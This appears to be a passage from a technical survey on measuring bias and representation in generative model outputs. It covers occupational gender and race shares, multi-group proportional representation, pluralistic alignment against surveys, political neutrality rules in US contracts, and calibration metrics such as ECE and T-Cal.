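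Prediction-powered inference goes wrong if the human-labeled subset is not random. Suppose the true share is 20%, the judge's labels give 21.8%, and people label a calibration set with equal numbers of men and women. The judge's errors cancel in that set, so prediction-powered inference leaves the share at 21.8%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 20%, because it uses a separate error rate for each gender. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

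Both methods are less reliable when the judge's mistakes cluster in certain kinds of output. A judge may be accurate on lawyers called Maria and inaccurate on lawyers called Sam, and a calibration set with too few Sams will then overstate its accuracy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) therefore recommends drawing the hand-labelled items by the same procedure as the full sample. The Rogan–Gladen correction also cannot recover a label's true rate if the judge never uses that label. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged no faults, and concludes that a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate until people check some of the outputs.

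### Labels for people who do not exist

The correction assumes that every output has a true label. An invented person has no gender or race beyond what the output conveys, so "accuracy" has to mean agreement with something else, such as the prompt or human viewers' impressions.

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested their labelling model on 9,600 stories whose prompts stated the worker's gender. The label matched the stated gender in 90.5% of cases, was "none" in 4.0% and was the opposite gender in 5.5%. Some of the mismatches may not be mistakes, since 15.9% of the stories were in the first person without gendered pronouns and may not have indicated the worker's gender.

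For images, labels are judged against what people see. In Gupta and Brown's study, one author checked 50 of the 8,000 images, and the classifier agreed on 48. That result is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 86% to above 99%. Balestri describes the labels as perceived presentation, not identity. Both studies used a program that assigns everyone to one of two genders, so neither could count non-binary people.

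Race is even harder to measure. In *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers that, on real photographs, were 98% accurate for gender, 95% for age (under 40 or not) and only 77% for race, which had seven categories. The two error rates in the formula then become a seven-by-seven table, and someone has to label enough examples of each category to fill it in. Jung and colleagues also warn that sorting people into fixed categories oversimplifies identity.

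Some researchers also measure skin tone, because it is a continuous quantity that does not depend on racial categories. Balestri's program labelled about 96% of the people drawn by both models as White, but the people Gemini drew had darker skin on average than those drawn by OpenAI's model. Make-up may explain part of this difference, because Gemini drew mostly women, often with blush on their cheeks, which the colour measurement registered as darker skin.

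### Multi-group proportional representation

Even with perfect labels, counting one attribute at a time can miss a gap in a combination, as in the earlier example of a model with no women over sixty. Jung and colleagues look for such gaps with multi-group proportional representation (MPR), a measure that some of them had first proposed for image search:

$$\mathrm{MPR}(\mathcal C,G,R)=\sup_{c\in\mathcal C}\left|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[c(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim R}[c(x)]\right|.$$

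Here $G$ is the distribution of the model's images for a prompt, $R$ is the target reference population, and each function $c$ in the set $\mathcal C$ assigns an image a number based on the person's attributes. MPR is the largest gap between the average of $c$ over $G$ and its average over $R$, for any $c$ in $\mathcal C$.

Jung and colleagues mostly use decision trees. A tree of depth 1 returns +1 or −1 depending on one attribute, such as whether the person is a woman. A tree of depth 2 can use two attributes, and so on. They prove that for trees of depth $\ell$, MPR is twice the largest total variation distance over any $\ell$ attributes. In the example with no older women, suppose the reference is 25% each younger women, older women, younger men and older men. Gender and age each match the reference when measured separately, so trees of depth 1 give an MPR of 0. But the outputs are half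 younger women and half older men, so trees of depth 2 give an MPR of 1, out of a maximum of 2.

The tester has to estimate MPR from $k$ generated images and $m$ reference images. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most

$$2\mathcal R_G(\mathcal C)+2\mathcal R_R(\mathcal C)+B\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\tfrac1k+\tfrac1m\right)\ln\tfrac2\delta},$$

where $B$ is the range of the functions. $\mathcal R$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well some function in $\mathcal C$ can match random labels on the sample. It grows with the depth of the trees and shrinks with the number of images. (Jung and colleagues print $1/(k+m)$ in place of $1/k+1/m$. That can't be right, because a huge reference set would then make up for having only ten generated images.)

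Finer groups need more samples. If a model matches its reference perfectly and a tester draws 1,000 images, chance alone will put the observed gender shares about 0.013 from the reference in total variation distance, on average. For 28 equally common combinations of gender, age band and race, the average distance is about 0.066, and reducing it to 0.013 would take about 27,000 images. Jung and colleagues note that 27 attributes can define more than seven billion combined groups, which would need billions of images. Shallow trees keep the number of groups manageable by ignoring the finest combinations.

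They generated 1,000 images per prompt with older open models and compared them with FairFace, a set of real faces chosen for balance across gender, age and race. For "terrorist", the score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 rose from 0.48 with trees of depth 1 to 0.79 with trees of depth 3, far more than chance would add. The trees also show where the largest gap lies. The worst-case tree for "attractive" included a split on whether the person was White in all seven models they tested, and the tree for "thug" included a split on whether the person was Black in six of them.

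Jung and colleagues tested three existing methods for reducing gender imbalance on images of chief executives. All three did well when scored on gender alone, but much worse when age and race were added. With race included, one scored worse than the unmodified model. Scores also depend on the reference used for comparison. Women did most of the programming of ENIAC, an early computer, and an image search for its programmers returns mostly women. For this prompt, a model adjusted for gender parity scored 0.03 against an equal split and 0.32 against the search results (lower is better).

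### What recent models produce

The largest measurement of text models, *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), avoided the labelling problem by having the models fill in each worker's gender and ethnicity on a form. It collected more than a million profiles across 41 US occupations, with 10,000 per occupation from each of GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium, and 1,000 per occupation from DeepSeek V3.1. But a form forces the model to choose a gender, so the shares may differ from those in free-form stories.

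Most models gave nearly all workers in a given occupation the same gender. In the median occupation, the share with the same gender was 100% for DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% for GPT-4, and 89% for Gemini.

The majority gender in the models' outputs often differed from that in the real workforce. Women are 23% of US chefs, but all four models made most of their chefs women. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, compared with 20% in reality. The majority gender was reversed in 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model, and 20 of those 27 reversals were towards women. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) reports a similar lean towards women in stories about 106 occupations. Women made up more than 80% of the characters in 35 of the occupations, while men did so in only five.

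For ethnicity, van der Linden and colleagues found that the share of White workers was on average 31 percentage points below US labour statistics and the share of Black workers 9 points below, while the share of Hispanic workers was 17 points above and that of Asian workers 12 points above. Part of the White shortfall arises because a Hispanic worker can also count as White in the official statistics, whereas the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of their workers. This difference doesn't matter much for some of the more extreme results, such as Gemini's housekeepers, 99.9% of whom were Hispanic.

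Post-training may explain some of the shift towards women. Gadhia and colleagues compared four stages of OLMo 3, an open model with published training data and intermediate versions. They generated 9,600 stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state a gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage of post-training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. A 3.14-fold increase in odds would raise a job's share of female characters from 20% to 44%, or from 50% to 76%. The ranking of jobs changed much less, and carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women.

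The first step is the least certain, because the base model can't follow instructions and received a differently worded prompt. The later stages shared a prompt, but their confidence intervals overlap. The training data for the first stage do not explain the rise, because they contain only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and the people they mention in these occupations are usually men.

Open image models, by contrast, over-represent men. Across Gupta and Brown's 8,000 images, 76.4% of the people were classified as men, or about 79% after correcting for classifier error, if the classifier is 96% accurate for both genders. On average, the share of women was 20 to 31 percentage points lower than in the US workforce, depending on the version of Stable Diffusion. Women are 48% of US scientists but 1% to 18% of the scientists in the images. Across successive versions, the share of men rose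 from 77% in version 1.5 to 81% in SDXL, then fell to 70% in version 3 Medium.

Smaller studies of other image models had similar results. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) used 50 images for each of 30 professions, and three of the four models drew mostly men as chief executives, pilots and scientists. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, drew women for only 11 of 67 occupations in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026). But Balestri's results for Gemini show that not every image model favours men.

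### Equal shares and unequal quality

A model could make half of the lawyers it generates women and still give all the women the same name and the same case, while the men all differ. Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026) prove in *Equalized Generative Treatment* that matching group shares never rules this out. If all groups are equally common in the target, then for any overall distance from it, however small, some model at that distance has exactly the right shares but fits one group worse than all the others, by almost as much as the overall distance.

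They propose a further requirement, equalized generative treatment. Let $P_a$ be the distribution of real examples from group $a$ and $Q_a$ the distribution of the model's outputs about that group. For every pair of groups $a$ and $b$,

$$\left|D_f(P_a\,\|\,Q_a)-D_f(P_b\,\|\,Q_b)\right|\le\delta,$$

where $D_f$ is an f-divergence, a family of distances that includes total variation distance and the KL divergence.

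The experiments measured precision, the share of a model's outputs that resemble real examples, and recall, the share of real examples that the model could have produced. They compared biographies written by four small language models with real ones from Wikipedia, after discarding outputs until the gender shares matched. The gap between men and women still reached 25.4 points in precision and 15.1 in recall. In most cases precision was higher for women and recall for men, so the biographies of women were more realistic but covered less of the real variety. For two face generators, the gaps reached 3.2 and 7.7 points.

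Vérine and colleagues reduced the gaps by training on whichever group the model fitted worst. For one face generator, the gap in the sum of precision and recall fell from 2.2 points to 0.3, but recall for the better-served group also fell, from 91.7% to 86.6%. The language models improved less, with the largest precision gap falling only from 25.4 points to 22.3.

A model that depicts every group equally badly meets this requirement, so the requirement makes sense only alongside a minimum standard of quality. Checking it also takes real examples of each group, which can themselves be biased. An alternative is to name the group in the prompt and compare the outputs directly. When Gadhia and colleagues did this, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied than its stories about men. Post-training made the stories about men much more varied but had little effect on those about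 women, which ended up less varied. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) takes the same approach on a larger scale. Of its 51,300 images from 27 systems, 30,240 come from prompts that name the person's ethnicity or nationality, sex and occupation. Such images show how a model depicts each group, but not how often it would depict that group if the prompt didn't name one.

### Comparing users with different names

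All of these measurements concern the people in the outputs. They don't measure whether the model treats its users, or the people they ask about, differently. A model could write equal numbers of male and female lawyers for everyone and still give worse career advice to users called Emily than to users called Greg. It could also treat all its users alike while making 18% of its lawyers women for each of them.

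Testers compare how a model treats different groups by using paired prompts that are identical except for a name. The method comes from labour economics, where researchers sent employers matching résumés under different names and counted the replies. One pair is weak evidence, because a model's responses also vary when the name stays the same. Pairing makes a test with many résumés much more sensitive. Suppose a model's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points between résumés and 2 points between repeated runs on the same résumé. The difference between the groups has a standard error of about 1.4 points if each group has 100 different résumés, but only about 0.3 points if the same 100 résumés are used under both names.

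A name can convey more than gender or ethnicity, so the choice of names can affect the results. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses five names for each combination of race and gender, and recalculates its results with each name left out in turn. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 25 popular names for each gender in one experiment. In another, it adds "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)" to gender-neutral names, which isolates gender from everything else a name suggests. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) notes that models split rare names into more tokens than common ones, so an apparent effect of ethnicity may partly be an effect of rarity.

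Recent tests of this kind have often found little. *EconEvals* (2025) measured how impatient six models' financial choices were for users with 36 different names. The only significant difference was in Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which scored 13.0% for women's names and 12.3% for men's. Comparing by race and by gender for each model makes 12 comparisons. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm among them is about 46%, so the Gemini result could easily be a false alarm.

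*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes two further studies. Vohra and Ravikiran made 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the names did. Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts to compare different ways of signalling the same group. The signals' effects overlapped only partly, and the size and direction of the measured bias depended on which signal the tester chose.

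## Measuring which viewpoints a model's answers represent

An attribute function can also label the opinion that an answer expresses. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) uses an example from the Pew Research Center, which asked Americans how much priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education. 54% called it a top priority, 34% called it important but not a top priority, 8% called it a lower priority, and 4% thought the government should not do it. A model that always answered "a top priority" would give a defensible answer every time, but its users would never learn that almost half of the respondents disagreed.

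### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to reflect such disagreement. Under Overton pluralism, the model presents every reasonable answer. (The Overton window is the range of policies the public considers acceptable.) An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population agrees with it. A single reply can meet this standard by making the case for each of the four priorities, so a per-output check can enforce it.

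In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) propose two scores for such a check. Coverage is the fraction of the views people hold that the reply includes, and validity is the fraction of the views in the reply that people hold. If people hold five views and a reply presents four, three of which are among those five, its coverage is 60% and its validity is 75%. Without the validity score, a model could improve its result by inventing views.

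Under steerable pluralism, the model answers from whatever perspective the user requests. If that perspective determines the answer, as with a request to argue for a smaller federal budget, one reply can show whether the model adopted it. But if the user asks for a typical Republican's answer, a tester needs many replies to see whether the model reflects the range of views among Republicans or repeats a stereotype.

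Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so 54% of its replies would be "a top priority". No single reply can satisfy or violate this. A model that presents all four views every time is Overton-pluralistic but not distributionally pluralistic. If a model matches the survey exactly, each user sees only one view. Sorensen and colleagues found early signs that post-training makes models match populations less well. Spectrum Tuning, covered in a later section, is designed to reverse this effect.

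Each aim also needs a group of people to measure the model against. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and mapped the 29 that specified both an aim and a group with real data. Some works count more than once.

| Aim | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

None of the Overton tests on this map checks whether a reply covers the views that people in a particular country or subgroup consider reasonable. Testing smaller groups would reveal errors that cancel out in a pooled population, as with the lawyers and nurses earlier, but each group would have fewer respondents. A share near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 respondents and 7 points with 50. If the tolerance is smaller than the standard error, a model can fail because of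 noise in the survey.

### Comparing a model with a survey

To measure distributional pluralism, testers usually put a survey's multiple-choice questions to the model, estimate how often it picks each option, and calculate how far the result is from the survey. The most common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Zheng and colleagues also used:

$$D_{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

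With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence reaches its maximum of 1 when the distributions have no answers in common. Unlike the KL divergence, it has the same value whichever distribution comes first, and it stays finite when the model never gives an answer that some people give.

For the model that always answers "a top priority", the survey distribution is $P$ = (0.54, 0.34, 0.08, 0.04), the model's distribution is $Q$ = (1, 0, 0, 0), and their average is $M$ = (0.77, 0.17, 0.04, 0.02). In the first KL term, each of the last three options has twice the share in $P$ that it has in $M$. Since $\log_2 2 = 1$, these options contribute 0.34 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.46. The first option contributes $0.54\log_2(0.54/0.77)$, or −0.28, so the term is 0.18. The second KL term is $\log_2(1/0.77)$, or 0.38. The divergence is the average of the two terms, 0.28. A model that picked among the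 four options at random would have a divergence of 0.14, so it would be closer to the public than the model that always gives the most popular answer.

The divergence penalises missing answers more heavily than total variation distance does. If people split 70–20–10 over three answers, a model that splits 60–30–10 and one that splits 70–30–0 are both 0.1 away in total variation distance, but their divergences are 0.010 and 0.057. Neither measure accounts for the order of the options. For ordered scales, researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale the probability has to move.

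### Reading, sampling or asking for the distribution

The result depends heavily on how the tester estimates the model's distribution. One method is to read the probability the model assigns to each option letter as the next token. If the reply is a single letter, these probabilities are the sampling distribution, so repeated sampling would approach the same shares but take more computation. Another method is to prompt the model to write out the percentages.

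*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared both methods with a third, in which the model writes 30 answers in one reply, as if 30 people had responded. The models answered as particular groups, such as Democrats or the people of a given country. The table gives the average total variation distance from the groups' real answers.

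| Model | Token probabilities | 30 answers in one reply | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

Giving every option the same probability scored 0.363, so by token probabilities all three models did worse than random choice. GPT-4's main problem was putting too much probability on one option, since adjusting the temperature reduced its distance from 0.550 to 0.273. Some of the difference between the last two columns is noise, because even 30 draws from the true distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average.

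Newer work has found the same gap. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B name a destination for a traveller flying from Indianapolis. In 300 separate requests it named only two places, but when asked once for a distribution it listed 35. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models were closer to human data when they stated a distribution than when they were sampled. Models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to be closer when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when stating distributions. The two methods can even disagree about which answer is most popular, and *Speak vs. Know* (2026) measures this disagreement for opinion questions.

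A tester can check stated percentages from one reply. They show what the model has learned about a population, but not how often it will give each opinion to users who ask for one. The string of 30 answers doesn't show this either, because the model can balance later answers against earlier ones, which it can't do across separate conversations. Testing a requirement on what users receive therefore takes token probabilities or repeated sampling.

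*Survey Response Generation* (2025) identifies two problems with token probabilities: a model may begin its reply with "My answer is" instead of a letter, and many commercial services return probabilities only for the most likely tokens, which may not include every option. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that reasoning before answering narrowed the spread of answers, apparently because the model committed to one justification.

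### Building a population from many prompts

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, estimate public opinion without using any survey answers. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model chooses attributes that matter for the question, such as religion or education, in addition to age and gender. Public statistics supply each attribute's shares in the country.
2. The system combines the attributes into groups and drops implausible combinations.
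3. A language model writes a persona for each group, then several different perspectives that people in the group might hold.
4. A language model answers the question from each perspective. The system averages the answers within each group and then across groups.

Demographic Pluralism was tested on 28,763 combinations of country and question, using four open models with up to 14 billion parameters. It reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence, by 8.4% to 26.4% compared with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that averages the predictions of models trained on texts from different communities. Squaring the average distances gives a reduction in the divergence of roughly 16% to 46%.

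Some of the gain may come from averaging. Wu and colleagues read the token probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which turns a 60–40 split into about 98–2. A method that averages many of these predictions has an advantage over one that averages few, even if its groups are unrealistic. Weighting all groups equally also worked slightly better than weighting them by population. Population weights should do better if the predictions for each group are accurate, but Wu and colleagues found larger errors for groups with more weight. A closer match to the country's total is therefore weak evidence that the method represents each group's views correctly.

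### From multiple choice to free text

Most people don't ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, so a good match with a survey matters to them only if it carries over to ordinary replies. Jo's results suggest it may not. Jo trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on Pew questions and the share of people who chose each answer. On questions the model had not seen, the average Wasserstein distance between its answers and the survey's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. In another test, training on one topic improved the match on nearly every other topic, and training on politics especially helped with questions about trust in institutions.

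Jo then generated 100 free-form replies to each of eight prompts, including questions about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and found no discernible difference from the original model's replies. The comparison covers one small model and relies on one researcher's reading, but it shows that training can greatly improve a survey score by changing how often a model chooses each letter, while its free text stays much the same.

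The training also made the model do worse on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo trained another copy on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess how 100 people responded to prompts such as "name something people read". This copy's answers moved closer to the public's, but it told jokes without punchlines and left about a third of its stories unfinished.

Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, measured free text directly, using Goodreads reviews of 100 books. For each book, they grouped the sentences of 1,000 human reviews by meaning, so that each group covered one aspect of the book. They described each review by how many of its sentences fell into each group, and sorted the reviews into five clusters, which they call perspectives. They then checked which clusters reviews written by language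 models fell into.

When given a different persona for each review, a small Gemini 2.5 model covered 97.9% of the aspects in the human reviews. But its reviews of a book fell into an average of only 1.6 of the five perspectives, compared with 4.9 for human reviews that weren't used to define them. Each Gemini review combined the aspects in much the same way. GPT-4.1 mini covered fewer aspects (65.5%) but more perspectives (2.5). The star ratings were also too uniform. With personas, GPT-4.1 mini's ratings averaged 3.48 stars, close to the human average of 3.52, but their standard deviation was 0.70, compared with 1.30 for human ratings.

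A perspective in this study is a mixture of topics, not a position for or against the book, and some groups contained both praise and complaints. Coverage rises with the number of reviews, so it can be compared only between samples of the same size.

### Mirrored prompts

Tests of political even-handedness measure whether a model treats opposing sides alike, regardless of how popular each view is. Anthropic's Paired Prompts, published in 2025, covers 60 categories and nine types of task, according to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs subjects such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and the Second Amendment. It has the model argue for and against each, then scores separately whether the replies match in tone and in helpfulness. An enthusiastic essay about one president and a dutiful essay about another may each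 be acceptable alone, so a tester can detect the bias only by comparing them.

As with paired names, a single pair is weak evidence of bias. An unbiased model that refuses 10% of requests at random will refuse exactly one prompt of a pair 18% of the time. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family rejected the premise for only one of the countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, while no other model exceeded 2.8%. Randomly rejecting about 13% of prompts would also produce the 22.3%, so a tester has to check whether the differences consistently disadvantage the same countries.

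Showing that a model is even-handed takes many replies. Suppose it fully helps with about 90% of requests from each side. An equivalence test with 90% power then needs about 780 replies per side to show that the two rates are within 5 percentage points of each other.

Many countries have more than two political sides. *Polistemics* (2026) scored how well models handled information about the positions of German parties. In the baseline condition, scores for each party ranged from 94% to 99%. When the information was missing, vague or contradictory, the gap between the highest and lowest party scores averaged 4.7 points for the GPT model, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. In one case with missing information, Qwen's score for the left-wing party Die Linke was 28 points below its scores for the other parties. The average gaps overstate the bias somewhat, because the highest and lowest of several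 noisy scores will differ even if a model treats every party equally.

### The neutrality rule in US government contracts

US federal agencies must now require political neutrality in new contracts for language models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, requires agencies to apply two principles from a July 2025 executive order, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Ideological neutrality means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and that developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The memo exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless renewed. It mentions pairs of political prompts as one way to test for bias, but sets no threshold.

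The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turns the memo into a contract clause. By default, a system may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for bias, using prompt pairs and ambiguous questions where feasible, and confirm every year that the system still complies. If a contractor fails to correct a violation, the department can withhold payment or end the contract.

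Other agencies followed in October 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, introduced AI contract language that took effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The agency issued it ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A revised draft had kept the neutrality requirement (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). The Pentagon issued guidance to its own buyers later that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

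The Department of Energy's clause provides for test prompts that the government defines or approves, and it sets a target of no systematic difference between sides. But it doesn't specify how to label a reply, how large a difference is acceptable or how many replies to collect, so two testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. An early GSA draft would have let the government test models without disclosing its methods, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). Keeping the methods secret would make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the test, but it would also prevent the developer from checking the result.

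The neutrality rule conflicts with distributional pluralism on partisan questions. If a model's replies matched public opinion on which party governs better, each reply would take a side, which the rule forbids by default. The replies as a whole would also favour the more popular party, unless the parties were tied.

### Whether a model should match public opinion

The case for matching a population is strongest when someone will study many outputs together. Researchers use language models to try out survey questions before they pay human respondents, and to simulate how groups behave. A model that always gave the majority view would be useless for both, because it would predict that everyone agrees. Matching a population may also matter for chatbots, because public debate may narrow if millions of people get the same opinion from the same model.

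But an individual user sees only one reply. If 100 people asked a perfectly matched model about education spending, about four would hear only that the government should not increase it, and would not learn that 96% of survey respondents chose another answer. A reply that set out the main views, with the share of people who hold each, would serve them better. A tester could also check its figures against the survey without drawing another sample. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives in one reply.

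A reply can't list every view when it has room for only one choice, such as a film recommendation or the opinion of a character in a story. How often the model makes each choice then matters again. Listing every view can also create false balance by making a fringe position look as well supported as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, but note that the models of the time were bad at this.

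Factual questions raise another objection. If 30% of a population wrongly believed that a safe vaccine was dangerous, a model matched to that population would repeat the error in 30% of its replies. Matching opinion only on questions without a correct answer would avoid this. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people would accept it. The second criterion would count a nearly universal mistake as correct. Relying on verification alone avoids that problem, although people will still disagree about which questions the evidence has settled. The model can always accurately report how many people believe the error.

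The hardest objection to answer is that popular views may be unjust. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a matched model would express harmful opinions as often as the population holds them, and they suggest excluding unreasonable answers first. But if a view held by 20% of people were excluded, a view held by 60% would make up 75% of the remaining answers, so the model would no longer match the population. Their main definition of "reasonable" also would not exclude an unjust majority view, because it covers any view with wide support. To exclude such a view, someone would have to overrule the majority on moral grounds and defend that decision instead of appealing to the survey.

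Wu and Bodhwani respond by separating what people believe from how a system should act on those beliefs. A model that estimates public opinion has to reproduce a majority view accurately even when it is unjust, or users will underestimate how common the view is, but a model that gives advice doesn't have to reproduce it.

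## Calibration of stated confidence and of random choices

"Calibration" has several meanings in work on generative models. Confidence calibration means that the probability a model states matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Sampling fidelity means that the frequencies a model produces match the probabilities it is asked to sample with. For example, a model told to answer "heads" with a probability of 70% should do so in about 700 of 1,000 separate requests. Some researchers, including Smith and colleagues, also use "calibration" for matching any target average, such as the share of lawyers who are female.

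A model's stated confidence can be calibrated when its random choices are not, and vice versa. For example, a model that always predicts heads with 50% confidence for a fair coin flip has perfectly calibrated confidence, but its answers can't serve as random coin flips because they are always heads.

### Expected calibration error

Suppose a model gives 500 answers with 80% confidence. One wrong answer is no evidence of a fault, because a calibrated model would get about 100 of them wrong. But if only 350 are right, the accuracy is 70%. The standard error for a calibrated model is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/500}$, or 1.8 percentage points, so 70% is 5.6 standard errors below the stated confidence. A calibrated model would score this low in fewer than one in ten million such sets. An equivalence test with 90% power needs about 690 answers at this confidence level to show that the true accuracy is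 between 75% and 85%. Each additional confidence level with similar accuracy needs about 690 more.

The usual summary over all levels is the expected calibration error (ECE). If $c$ is the stated confidence, then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\Pr(\text{correct}\mid c)-c\,\bigr|.$$

A model that gives every answer with 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.1. Gopalan and Hu (2025) show in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that the ECE equals the total variation distance between the distribution of real confidence and outcome pairs and the distribution that would occur if every stated probability were true. A tester who sees one answer can therefore tell this model from a calibrated one at most 55% of the time.

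Calibration matters to people who act on stated probabilities. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, getting wet is nine times as bad as carrying an umbrella on a dry day, so it is worth carrying one whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecasts are calibrated, no other rule based on the forecast alone does better. If they are not, acting as if they were falls short of the best such rule by at most twice the ECE, for any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1.

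Calibrated confidence can still be useless for deciding which answers to check. Suppose a model is right on 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and gets equal numbers of each. If it always states its average accuracy, 79%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for easy and hard questions. A model with the same accuracy that states 98% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones is also calibrated, and much more informative. The average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) is lower for the second model, at 0.130 compared with 0.166. A calibration requirement therefore needs to be paired with a requirement on a score of this kind.

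Overall calibration can also hide opposite errors, as pooling did for the lawyers and nurses. A model could, for example, be overconfident about law and underconfident about medicine. Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires calibration within each of many chosen groups.

### Bins and the tests that correct for them

When confidence can take any value, few answers share exactly the same one. Testers therefore sort answers into bins, such as 70% to 80%, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Binning introduces two errors that work in opposite directions.

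Narrow bins make a well-calibrated model look less calibrated than it is. Chance moves the accuracy in each bin up or down, and because the ECE uses absolute values, these deviations add up instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 500 answers spread evenly over ten bins between 50% and 100%, its measured ECE will average about 0.04.

Wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 71% confidence, and on 70% of an equal number it gives with 79% confidence. The bin from 70% to 80% then has an average confidence and an accuracy of 75%, so the measured calibration error is zero, although the stated confidence is off by nine points in both groups.

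Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *T-Cal*, designed a test that removes the upward bias. Let $y_j$ be 1 if answer $j$ is right and 0 otherwise, let $c_j$ be its confidence, and let bin $i$ hold $n_i$ of the $n$ answers. For right-or-wrong outcomes, their statistic amounts to

$$T=\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\left[\Bigl(\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j\in i}(y_j-c_j)\Bigr)^2-\frac{1}{n_i^2}\sum_{j\in i}(y_j-c_j)^2\right].$$

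The first term is the squared gap between accuracy and confidence. The second subtracts what chance adds to it, so $T$ averages zero for a calibrated model. For the 350 correct answers out of 500, the terms are 0.01 and 0.00044. The test repeats the calculation at several bin widths to avoid depending on one choice of bins, and it rejects calibration if the error is large enough at any width.

T-Cal works only if the calibration error changes smoothly with confidence. If a model could be overconfident at 71.1%, underconfident at 71.2% and so on at ever finer scales, no finite sample would reliably reveal the miscalibration. As with any significance test, passing T-Cal does not prove that a model is calibrated.

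The ECE can also jump when predictions barely change, and no correction for chance can remove this weakness. For example, a model is calibrated if it gives "yes" a probability of 50% on two questions, one whose answer is always yes and one whose answer is always no. If it moves to 50.1% on the first and 49.9% on the second, its ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499. Gopalan and Hu point out that binning doesn't solve this, because the result then depends on whether the number of equal bins is odd, which puts both predictions in the middle bin, or even, which separates them.

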